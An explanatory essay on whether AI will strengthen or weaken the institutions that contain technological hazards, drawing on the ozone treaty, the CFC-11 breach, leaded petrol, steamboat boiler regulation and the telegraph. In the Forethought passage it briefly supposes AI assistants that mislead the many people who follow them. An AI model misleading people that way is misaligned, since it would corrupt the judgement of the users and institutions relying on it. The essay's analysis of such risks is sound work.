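# How AI Changes the Institutions That Managed Earlier Technological Risks

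## How earlier technological risks were contained

Societies manage dangerous technologies through institutions, which are lasting sets of roles, rules and organisations for doing a particular job. Examples include peer review, drug regulators and the bodies that run treaties. Over the past century, such institutions have had to deal with nuclear weapons, industrial chemicals, vehicle exhaust and engineered microbes, with results ranging from very good to shamefully slow. Artificial intelligence (AI) also poses dangers, but scientists, regulators, journalists, diplomats and emergency planners have started to use it in their daily work. It may therefore change how well societies cope with dangers unrelated to AI, such as pandemics or toxic chemicals.

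A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a pathogen, a chemical or a weapon, regardless of what society does about it. Containment capacity is society's general ability to notice a hazard, agree on it, make rules, enforce them and respond when they fail. It is general because the same laboratories, courts and ministries help contain many hazards, so a country that lets these institutions decay is less able to contain any of those hazards.

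Much of containment capacity also depends on state capacity and epistemics. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through its staff, money, information and authority. Epistemics are the ways people and institutions work out what is true and what to do. A country can have one without the other. For example, a ministry may know which factories are poisoning a river but have no inspectors to send, or it may have plenty of inspectors but have them test for the wrong chemical.

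### Five steps

Containment breaks down into five steps, and different people usually carry out each of them.

| Step | What has to happen | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone predicts the harm or measures it | University and government scientists, monitoring networks, doctors |
| Agree | Enough people accept that the harm is real and worth acting on | Journals and their reviewers, expert panels, the press, elected politicians |
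| Make rules | An authority sets limits, bans or duties | Legislatures, regulators, treaty conferences |
| Enforce | Someone checks compliance and acts on breaches | Inspectors, customs officers, courts, treaty bodies |
| Respond | Someone limits the damage when the rules fail, and repairs the rules | Emergency services, health agencies, ministries, treaty members |

These steps do not always happen in order. Governments sometimes make rules before experts agree, and an inspector who finds a breach has detected a new problem, so the process starts again.

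### Ozone: from prediction to treaty

The depletion of the ozone layer illustrates all five steps. A thin layer of ozone in the stratosphere shields life from harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that industry used mainly as refrigerants and aerosol propellants.

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, worked out where these gases end up. CFCs react with very little and barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. That made them pleasant to work with, and it also left them no obvious exit from the lower atmosphere. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would last for 40 to 150 years and drift upwards until, at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light split them and released chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom would then pass through two reactions:

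Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged and able to start the cycle again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The calculation also implied that any damage would keep growing for some time after people first noticed it, because gas already in the lower atmosphere would continue moving upward.

Some governments acted while this was still a prediction, and the United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. The evidence of actual loss came from routine monitoring. British scientists had monitored ozone in Antarctica since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers, recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that supervising and checking the incoming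 readings was part of the job. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that springtime ozone had fallen considerably. Existing models, which covered a single latitude in the northern hemisphere, had suggested that changes would stay small for at least another decade.

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had recorded the same loss. According to a reconstruction on RealClimate, a blog that climate scientists run, NASA's team noticed the low values in 1984, contrary to the popular story that its software threw them away as errors and nobody looked. The software flagged every value below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, because nobody before 1983 had observed a value under 200 and the sensor had no calibration for one. When the team processed the October 1983 data, it saw a surge of flags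 and compared the data with the only public ground readings from Antarctica, taken at the South Pole. Those readings were about 300, but they were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Japanese measurements that would have helped appeared in December 1984, but few people saw them. By then the NASA team trusted its data enough to submit an abstract for a conference in August 1985, but Farman and colleagues published in May. On this account, NASA was delayed mostly because groups that each had part of the evidence communicated poorly.

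Scientists took another two years to agree on the cause of the ozone hole. Some suspected a change in air movements, and others suspected the solar cycle. The 1974 calculation had covered only reactions between gases. In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chlorine was reacting on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds. A NASA aircraft campaign over Antarctica in August and September 1987 supplied the decisive measurements.

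Governments agreed to control CFC emissions without waiting for the results. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a commentary on Rowland and Molina's research, recounts that they adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on an emissions protocol in September 1987. They adopted this Montreal Protocol on 16 September, while the aircraft were still flying. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a full phase-out. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) notes in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the protocol is one of the few treaties that every state has ratified.

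The treaty's members also have a standing method for agreeing on facts. Every four years, WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), lists co-chairs from Britain, the United States and Rwanda for the current edition, which draws on hundreds of experts. Under NOAA's published timetable, outside reviewers received the drafts in late April 2026, journals had to accept every cited paper by 1 June, and a panel met in Geneva in July to review the executive summary. The assessment therefore relies on ordinary peer review for every paper it cites, so anything that weakens peer review also weakens the advice the treaty's members receive.

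Despite good procedure, the treaty's rules still have flaws. They exempt ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of such production would escape into the air and that production would decline. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, they project that 3.6 per cent will escape from 2024 to 2100 if nothing changes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

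### Ozone: catching a breach

Under the treaty, governments report their own production of CFCs and police the factories within their borders. The case of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam, exposed the weakness of relying on governments to monitor themselves.

Countries were supposed to stop producing CFCs by 2010, and they had reported CFC-11 production close to zero since 2006. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen at an increasing rate as old foam and equipment leaked the last of their stock. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that it fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and that the decline then slowed by about half.

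Two other measurements also suggested that emissions had risen. Most CFC emissions occur in the northern hemisphere, and air takes time to mix across the equator, so the difference in concentration between the hemispheres follows the rate of emission. That difference had grown by 50 per cent. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or about 25 per cent (a gigagram is a thousand tonnes). More detailed simulations suggested that shifts in the stratosphere might account for as much as half of that increase. Leaks from old buildings seemed an unlikely source, because such leaks should have shown up early in US emissions, which had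 been falling, so the remaining explanation was unreported new production.

Measurements at Mauna Loa are taken too far from Asia to show which province emissions came from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather-driven models of how plumes travel. They traced a rise of 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year to eastern mainland China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because few stations take frequent measurements near other possible sources. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group working on the ground, had already found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry, according to EIA's *New atmospheric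 study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

China responded quickly once the evidence was public, carrying out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announcing tougher enforcement. Global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the breach. The inspectors found some illegal production, but far too little to explain the rise, so the evidence that the remedy had worked came from atmospheric measurements rather than factory visits. The extra emissions began about five years before they were reported and fell about a year after, but foam from those years will keep leaking for decades.

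Enforcement was easier here than for other hazards because CFC-11 leaves a trace in the open air, which a laboratory in Hawaii or South Korea can sample without asking the government responsible. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, concludes that physical assets are far easier to govern than non-physical ones. But this advantage depends on continued monitoring, and WMO warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing as the monitoring network shrinks (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

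The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. WMO expects ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066 if current policies hold.

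CFCs had very little effect on the institutions that dealt with them. Manufacturers lobbied for weak rules out of commercial interest, and governments created new bodies, such as the treaty's secretariat, in response to the hazard. But the chemicals themselves did not change how referees reviewed papers, how delegations bargained or how chemists at Mauna Loa analysed flasks of air.

### Leaded petrol, and the question about AI

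The ozone case makes the record of containing technological risks look better than it is. Nuclear proliferation does too, to a degree. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, though the risk of nuclear war remains. The case of leaded petrol helps correct this favourable impression.

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who later helped develop CFCs, found in 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Doctors had long known that lead was a poison, and in 1924 workers making the additive became delirious and several died. The US Surgeon General called a conference, and sales stopped. An expert committee found no grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

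For about four decades afterwards, industry-funded scientists dominated research on the health effects of lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who came to the subject by measuring lead to date the Earth, argued that people in industrial countries had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. US regulators ordered the first gradual reductions in 1973, and a US ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

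The steps for lead were the same as for ozone, and the United States had a health service, journals and courts throughout. People detected the danger almost at once but took half a century to agree on it. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* attributes part of past regulators' success to the slow spread of inventions, which gave society time to catch up. The history of lead shows that this time helps only when someone outside the industry uses it to investigate the risks.

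Money from the lead industry influenced the science, but a few technologies, including the printing press, changed the institutions around them much more deeply. AI belongs in this group. People now use it in each of the five steps, to search data for warning signs, summarise evidence, draft rules, choose which firms to inspect and inform the public in an emergency. Even the Ozone Secretariat's website links to a tool named OzoneGPT. AI may strengthen containment capacity by letting the same number of scientists, officials and inspectors notice more, check more and act sooner. Or it may erode that capacity by adding more material to journals, regulators' work and public debate than anyone has time to check, while the people in charge lose the skill to judge for themselves.

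## Why changed institutions make the past a weaker guide

Societies have avoided nuclear war since 1945, phased out CFCs and, far too late, taken lead out of petrol. It is tempting to treat this record as evidence that they will cope with the next dangerous technology too. How good that evidence is depends on how much the institutions behind it change. The argument has four steps:

1. The harm a society has suffered from past technologies reflects both the hazards it faced and its containment capacity.
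2. Anyone who predicts future harm from that record assumes that containment capacity will stay roughly the same.
3. AI is changing containment capacity, because people have started to use it in all five steps of containment.
4. The record therefore predicts future harm less well than it otherwise would.

A country that has had few chemical disasters may have relatively safe chemicals or excellent inspectors. A forecaster does not need to know which as long as both stay the same. Once the inspectors start to work differently, the forecaster needs to know how much of the country's safety came from them, and cannot work that out from the number of past disasters.

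Predictions based on the past record are less reliable if AI changes how well inspectors do their work, but the error could go in either direction. The predictions will overestimate future danger if AI makes inspectors better and underestimate it if AI makes them worse.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that society contains a hazard only if all five steps succeed, and that each step succeeds independently with the same probability, p. Society then contains the hazard with probability p⁵, and the hazard escapes with probability 1 − p⁵. These formulas are illustrative and do not estimate how well any real institution works.

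| Chance that each step works | Chance that all five work | Share of hazards that escape | Share that escape a second, separate attempt as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 22.6% | 5.1% |

A fall from 98 to 95 per cent at each step more than doubles the share of hazards that escape, and a rise from 98 to 99 per cent roughly halves it. Someone who worked on only one step might not notice either change, since it would mean only three more failures or one fewer in every hundred cases.

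Suppose society faces 100 hazards. With each step at 98 per cent, about 10 will escape, and luck alone will usually keep the number between 4 and 16. Luck tends to even out across hazards, but a change in containment capacity does not, because it affects every hazard at once. If AI might raise every step to 99 per cent or lower it to 95, and nobody knows which, the forecaster should expect either about 5 escapes or about 23. Adding more hazards would not narrow that range. The forecast has become less certain in both directions, and only separate evidence about how AI affects each step could show whether risk will rise or fall.

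Real institutions are less fragile than a chain of five links because when one check fails, another may work. China's official reports gave no sign of new CFC-11 production, but chemists found it by sampling the air. The last column of the table shows an extreme form of this redundancy, in which entirely separate people attempt all five steps again for every hazard that escapes. Far fewer hazards then escape, but their number is proportionally more sensitive to capacity. A fall in capacity from 98 to 95 per cent now multiplies escapes by more than five.

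Redundancy also works only if the checks fail for different reasons. Imagine a process with five steps, all of which must work to stop a hazard. Two people check each step, and each independently catches 90 per cent of problems. Together they catch 99 per cent at each step, so about 5 per cent of hazards escape the whole process. If both come to rely on the same AI model and make the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing, and about 41 per cent of hazards escape even though each person still catches 90 per cent of problems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a similar weakness. When many applications use one model, attackers can exploit a flaw in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. AI could also add redundancy if it makes different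 mistakes from the people it works with and they keep checking for themselves.

### The same problem in economics

Economists argued over a version of this problem in the 1970s. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Those models had this general form:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x contains outside influences such as government policy, and ε is random shocks. The function F and the numbers θ describe how the economy responds, and economists estimated θ from past data. To compare policies, they put different values of x into the model and calculated the outcomes. This works only if F and θ stay the same when policy changes.

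Lucas argued that they would not. F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations and so changes their behaviour. For consumer spending, Lucas built on work by Milton Friedman and John Muth and assumed that people spend a steady share of the income they expect over the long run. How much more they spend when this year's income rises then depends on whether such rises usually last. An economist could measure that response accurately for 20 years and still mispredict spending the next year if a new policy made rises in income more or less lasting.

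Forecasters using the models Lucas criticised had predicted the economy well over short periods, partly by re-estimating the equations often and correcting them for recent errors. They also made little use of data from before 1947, though that data would have been useful if the underlying relations were stable. Lucas concluded that good short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, regulators may successfully handle next year's suspect chemical much as they handled last year's, but that would be little evidence of how well they will perform once AI has changed how they gather evidence and choose whom to inspect.

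The comparison is imperfect because Lucas expected behaviour to change as people anticipated policy, whereas containment capacity can change because officials have new tools. Even in economics, relationships sometimes survived when the theory implied that they should break. US monetary policy seemed to have changed over several decades, yet statistical tests often found no break in how the economy behaved. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) argues that the policy changes were too small to disturb relationships that were not very sensitive to policy. Some economists have instead argued that the tests missed real breaks.

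If Rudebusch is right, the past is a weaker guide only if AI changes institutions by an amount that is large compared with how strongly safety depends on them. In the illustration above, a fall from 98 to 97.9 per cent at each step would raise the share of escapes only from 9.6 to about 10.1 per cent, so the record would remain a good guide.

### How AI could weaken containment

The philosopher Toby Ord offers useful terms for influences of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. A risk factor raises the chance of catastrophe from many hazards without being a hazard itself, and a security factor lowers that chance. War between great powers is a standard example of a risk factor, since it could push countries to build or use nuclear and biological weapons. Ord measures a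 risk factor by how much total risk would fall if the factor dropped to its lowest possible level. This puts risk factors and hazards on the same scale, and he suggests that great-power war may contribute as much existential risk as all natural hazards combined. The forum post *What is existential security?* quotes a passage in which he lists near-term changes to norms and institutions alongside direct work on the most pressing risks.

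Containment capacity is a security factor in Ord's sense. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI was already able to damage it before chatbots became popular. In one route they describe, the software that chooses what people see on social media promotes emotional and divisive posts to hold their attention. This deepens political division and makes elected representatives less willing to compromise, so legislation against all sorts of dangers gets harder to pass. Misinformation also lowers trust in public authorities, whose quarantines and vaccination campaigns work only if people cooperate. Rivalry between states over AI could also draw money and attention away from other dangers. Institutions that deal with those dangers may have little to spare. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the Biological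 Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of 1.4 million dollars, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe ways AI could make a particular hazard worse, such as by being used to design a pathogen. A forecaster then has to account for changes in both the hazard and the capacity to contain it. They do not expect AI to make asteroids or volcanoes more dangerous except through its general effects on society, so for these hazards only the capacity changes.

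Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map possible causes but do not estimate how strong each one is. They mostly leave out AI's benefits and say they do not assess the net effect. Some of the links are also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, describe research on the harms of social media as inconclusive and contested because it is hard to trace a social problem to a particular product.

Small losses of capacity could matter even if no single one looks serious. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI system causes it abruptly. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually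 minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

To illustrate the hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2035. Fake videos have become nearly impossible to distinguish from real ones, criminals break into household devices, mass surveillance has led people to censor themselves, and automated trading has made markets less stable. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. In this scenario, the past record would mislead people just when a disaster was near, because a society can go for years without a disaster while its ability to handle one declines. The imagined scenario does not show that such a decline is under way, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to tell when a society is close to the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual damage to institutions but think it unlikely to be existential.

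### How AI could strengthen containment

AI could also help societies deal with existential risks. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes three clusters of applications that could do this. Forethought, which published the paper, is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

- Epistemic tools help people see problems coming and decide what to do. Examples include forecasting systems, reliable fact-checkers and aids to moral reasoning.
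- Coordination tools help groups reach and keep agreements. AI could search for terms that suit every side, or help with verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. An AI inspector might confirm that a site holds no banned weapons without revealing anything else about it.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with one danger each, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, spotting outbreaks early or automating research on AI safety.

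The epistemic and coordination tools would improve containment in general, so they could lower the risk from hazards that nobody has thought of yet. A defense built for one kind of hazard can't do this. DNA screening, for example, doesn't protect against toxic chemicals.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt emphasise timing. Companies will probably build most valuable tools eventually, but AI is advancing so quickly that a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it addresses. They suggest speeding up these tools, for example by collecting specialised training data, directing computing power to them and preparing institutions to adopt them. The essay does not measure how well such tools work. They also warn that small groups could use coordination tools to seize and keep power, and that binding commitments could lock humanity into choices it is not yet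 wise enough to make.

Forethought's later essay *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers the order in which AI will change the world. AI might have modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very rapidly, so that extremely advanced systems arrive while the main institutions are much as they are now. The past would then still be a fair guide to how those institutions behave, but they would face a hazard unlike any before it. Alternatively, AI might first become part of how people find information, make decisions and cooperate, so that societies meet the largest challenges with different institutions. Those institutions might be much better at spotting mistakes, or many people might be following assistants that mislead them. Forethought considers these early changes important, but calls its answers tentative and is more confident that the order matters.

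### Will institutions have time to adapt?

The case so far assumes that AI will change institutions a good deal, and fairly soon. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the speed. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects may be enormous but will take decades. New AI methods can appear suddenly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and organisations have to rearrange their work to use the products safely. Electricity took almost 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

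Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a tool from Epic, a medical software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. If they are right, AI's effect on containment capacity may resemble the modest policy changes that Rudebusch described, at least for a long time.

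Part of this case is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor relied on a survey from August 2024, which found that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI has become far more capable since then, and many more people use it. An institution's work can also change before its leaders decide anything, because the people around it can adopt AI on their own. A hospital has to approve a diagnostic tool, but a scientist can ask a chatbot to help review a paper without telling the journal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that people turn to chatbots for advice on taxes and welfare, while governments are far behind in offering such a service.

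People who want to cause harm can move faster too. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to slowly adopt AI. They separate their forecast of gradual economic change from their views on misuse, where the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Their preferred defence is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. For example, they want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

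Resilience as a remedy depends on the same institutional capacity that is in question, because legislatures must fund it, agencies must work together and someone must spread warnings quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan write that decades of added procedure and veto points have "hobbled" US state capacity, and that the federal record on resilience is underwhelming. They also accept that there is a pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the rules and reviews that govern it, and that this problem exists even if adoption does not speed up. Their original essay leaves out military AI, so it offers little reassurance about nuclear decisions.

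A forum reply, *AI is not normal technology*, makes the more basic objection that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Slow change gives institutions time, but they may not use it, as with leaded petrol. The part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account that holds up best is their point about choice, restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, so institutions have many opportunities to influence the result, which is a reason to think the direction is not yet settled.

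### Is AI just one more social technology?

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi question whether AI is such a break with the past. They compare it to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which are social technologies, or systematic ways of reorganising relations among people. All of them make a complicated society manageable by throwing away detail. A price leaves out nearly everything about how a product was made, and a census category nearly everything about a person. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do something similar with enormous collections of text.

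The information a social technology leaves out affects who wins and who loses. In 19th-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting it. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with worse so that the mixture barely qualified for a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers knew something was wrong but struggled to explain a scheme that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to solve some old problems, create new ones, and cause similar quarrels. They reject the idea that AI will replace bureaucracy, because officials must choose between goals that have no common measure, such as military production and civilian needs in wartime, and better computation does not settle such choices.

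If this is right, societies have absorbed comparable changes before, and the record of surviving dangerous technologies already includes the effects of some of them. But containment capacity consists largely of markets and bureaucracies, so if AI is comparable to them, it could change that capacity considerably. A forecaster could still look at how well institutions adapted to earlier social technologies, but would have only a handful of cases to learn from. How far other inventions left institutions intact is a separate question. Farrell and Shalizi decline to make firm predictions.

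This account also explains why the same tool could help or harm detection. Statistical models trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and they may not signal that a case is unusual. Yet language models are good at combining information scattered across an organisation's many offices. In the ozone case, an AI system might have brought the scattered Antarctic measurements together months earlier. But it might also have discarded NASA's satellite readings as errors, because nobody had measured so little ozone in the decades of data it had learned from.

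## Earlier technologies that changed the institutions governing them

Several earlier technologies changed institutions far more than CFCs did, so AI is less of a break with the past than the example of CFCs alone would suggest. Steamboats led the United States to create its first federal safety regulator, and the telegraph moved decisions from ambassadors to their ministries. Nuclear weapons led governments to classify part of physics, while satellites and seismometers let governments check promises they previously had to take on trust.

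### Steamboats and the first federal safety regulator

Before steamboats, the US government licensed ships mainly to make sure they paid duties, and left passenger safety to the states and the courts. Steamboats strained this arrangement because they crossed state lines and their boilers blew up. The first major explosion came in 1816. A few states passed safety laws from 1826, but these had little substance or did not apply to boats passing through.

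The historian John G. Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) is the standard account of what followed. According to Burke, Americans thought government should help industry but never restrict it, and they trusted owners' self-interest to keep passengers safe. Mounting deaths and pressure from scientists weakened that belief. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, months after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and a much stronger one in 1852. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, questions part of this account, finding little evidence that Congress thought it lacked the constitutional power to regulate steamboats, but he agrees that it had never before regulated an industry so closely.

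The 1838 law failed for several reasons. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, often without knowing the applicants, and boat owners paid the inspectors five dollars for each boiler they passed. The law did not define a sound boiler, and because boats travelled through many districts, a captain could pick the most lenient inspector on the route. The law also made negligent officers liable for manslaughter, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years, and juries rarely convicted. One of its few technical rules required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have caused explosions.

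In 1852 Congress put nine supervising inspectors in charge and gave local inspectors fixed salaries. They could license and suspend engineers, and they tested each boiler every year by pumping it full of water at one and a half times its working pressure. The supervisors met every year to write new rules, and they collected reports on every accident. By their count, 1,571 people died on the western rivers in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. But Mashaw points out that the first figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated.

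Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested Burke's account with better data, combining corrected records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled. Their figures imply that explosions killed about 440 people in 1833–37 and about 900 in 1848–52. Travel more than quadrupled between those periods, so the risk per mile had halved before the new law took effect, although newspaper readers would have thought that steamboats were getting more dangerous.

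They then estimated an equation of this form:

log(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b₁(year) + b₂ log(average age of boats) + b₃ log(average number of people carried) + b₄(1 from 1853 onwards, otherwise 0)

The last term measures any sudden change when the 1852 law took effect. Its coefficient was −1.05, which means about 65 per cent fewer explosions than the other terms would predict. A similar term for the 1838 law showed no effect. The actual rate of explosions in 1853 was less than a quarter of the rate projected from the pre-1852 pattern, but by 1860 it was only about 40 per cent lower, because the projected rate kept falling. On these figures the law worked, and part of its effect was to bring forward an improvement that was already on its way.

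Even the 65 per cent may overstate the law's effect. Most explosions happened at or near the dock, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the paddle-wheel shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then dropped, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. In the years just before 1852, owners widely adopted a separate "doctor pump" that kept working at the dock, along with better gauges and stronger boiler ends. Langlois and colleagues checked their result by testing other start years for the law. They found no effect for 1848 or 1850 and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856. This suggests a real change around 1852, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the law from that of equipment that spread shortly before it. Richard Pierce, writing on the law site Jotwell in 2010, credits the inspectors with cutting explosions and losses by over 80 per cent within three years,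 without allowing for the pumps or the earlier trend.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have saved more lives than regulation. After an explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. They also disproved the popular theory that boilers exploded because the water inside split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Few people on the rivers heard about this, since the institute printed only 500 copies of its report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one, and Langlois and colleagues regard that year as a turning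 point. Their suggestion is plausible, but their equation can't test it because it includes no measure of what engineers knew.

In the *Claremont Review of Books*, a reviewer of Mashaw's later book goes further and argues that owners already had every reason to prevent explosions and lacked only the knowledge. But knowledge did not spread by itself. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) recounts that on the day the *Knoxville* blew up in New Orleans in 1850, its engineer had declined to buy a pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business. After 1852, inspectors could refuse a licence to someone like that. Officials could also be wrong, however. The Treasury had the Evans safety guard, a warning device, fitted to hundreds of boats by 1855, but it apparently worked badly, and resistance from engineers ended its use by the early 1860s.

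Containment capacity rose overall, but an effective regulator did not exist until 36 years after the first major boiler explosion. About 1,550 people died in explosions on the western rivers between the two laws. The change also came from outside the technology. Congress created a new institution because boilers were killing people, and its inspectors did not use steam engines to decide whether a boiler was safe.

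### The telegraph and the pace of diplomacy

The telegraph is a closer parallel to AI because diplomats used it in their own work. An ambassador in the early 19th century might wait weeks or months for instructions and had to make many decisions alone. When Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, received his first diplomatic telegram in the 1860s, he exclaimed that it was "the end of diplomacy", according to Spokojny (2023), in *Review Essay 516*.

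In *Under the Wire*, Nickles (2003) examined how the telegraph changed diplomacy through three crises: the War of 1812, the *Trent* affair of 1861 and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917. Steury (2004), reviewing the book, explains that messages that had taken weeks now took less than a day. Foreign ministries could demand more reports and send more orders, so decisions moved from embassies to capitals. The public, which had usually formed its opinions after a crisis was over, could now press for action during one. Nickles argues that the faster pace led statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed them towards war.

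The *Trent* affair shows how slow communication could affect a diplomatic crisis. On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys. The news spread quickly across the North by telegraph, and people there celebrated. But the transatlantic cable of 1858 had failed within weeks, so the news reached London only on 25 November, by ship. Palmerston's cabinet drafted an ultimatum, which Prince Albert softened so that President Lincoln could back down without humiliation. The ultimatum left on 1 December. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, raised the demands informally on 19 December and presented them officially on 23 December. Lincoln's cabinet agreed to release the envoys on 26 December.

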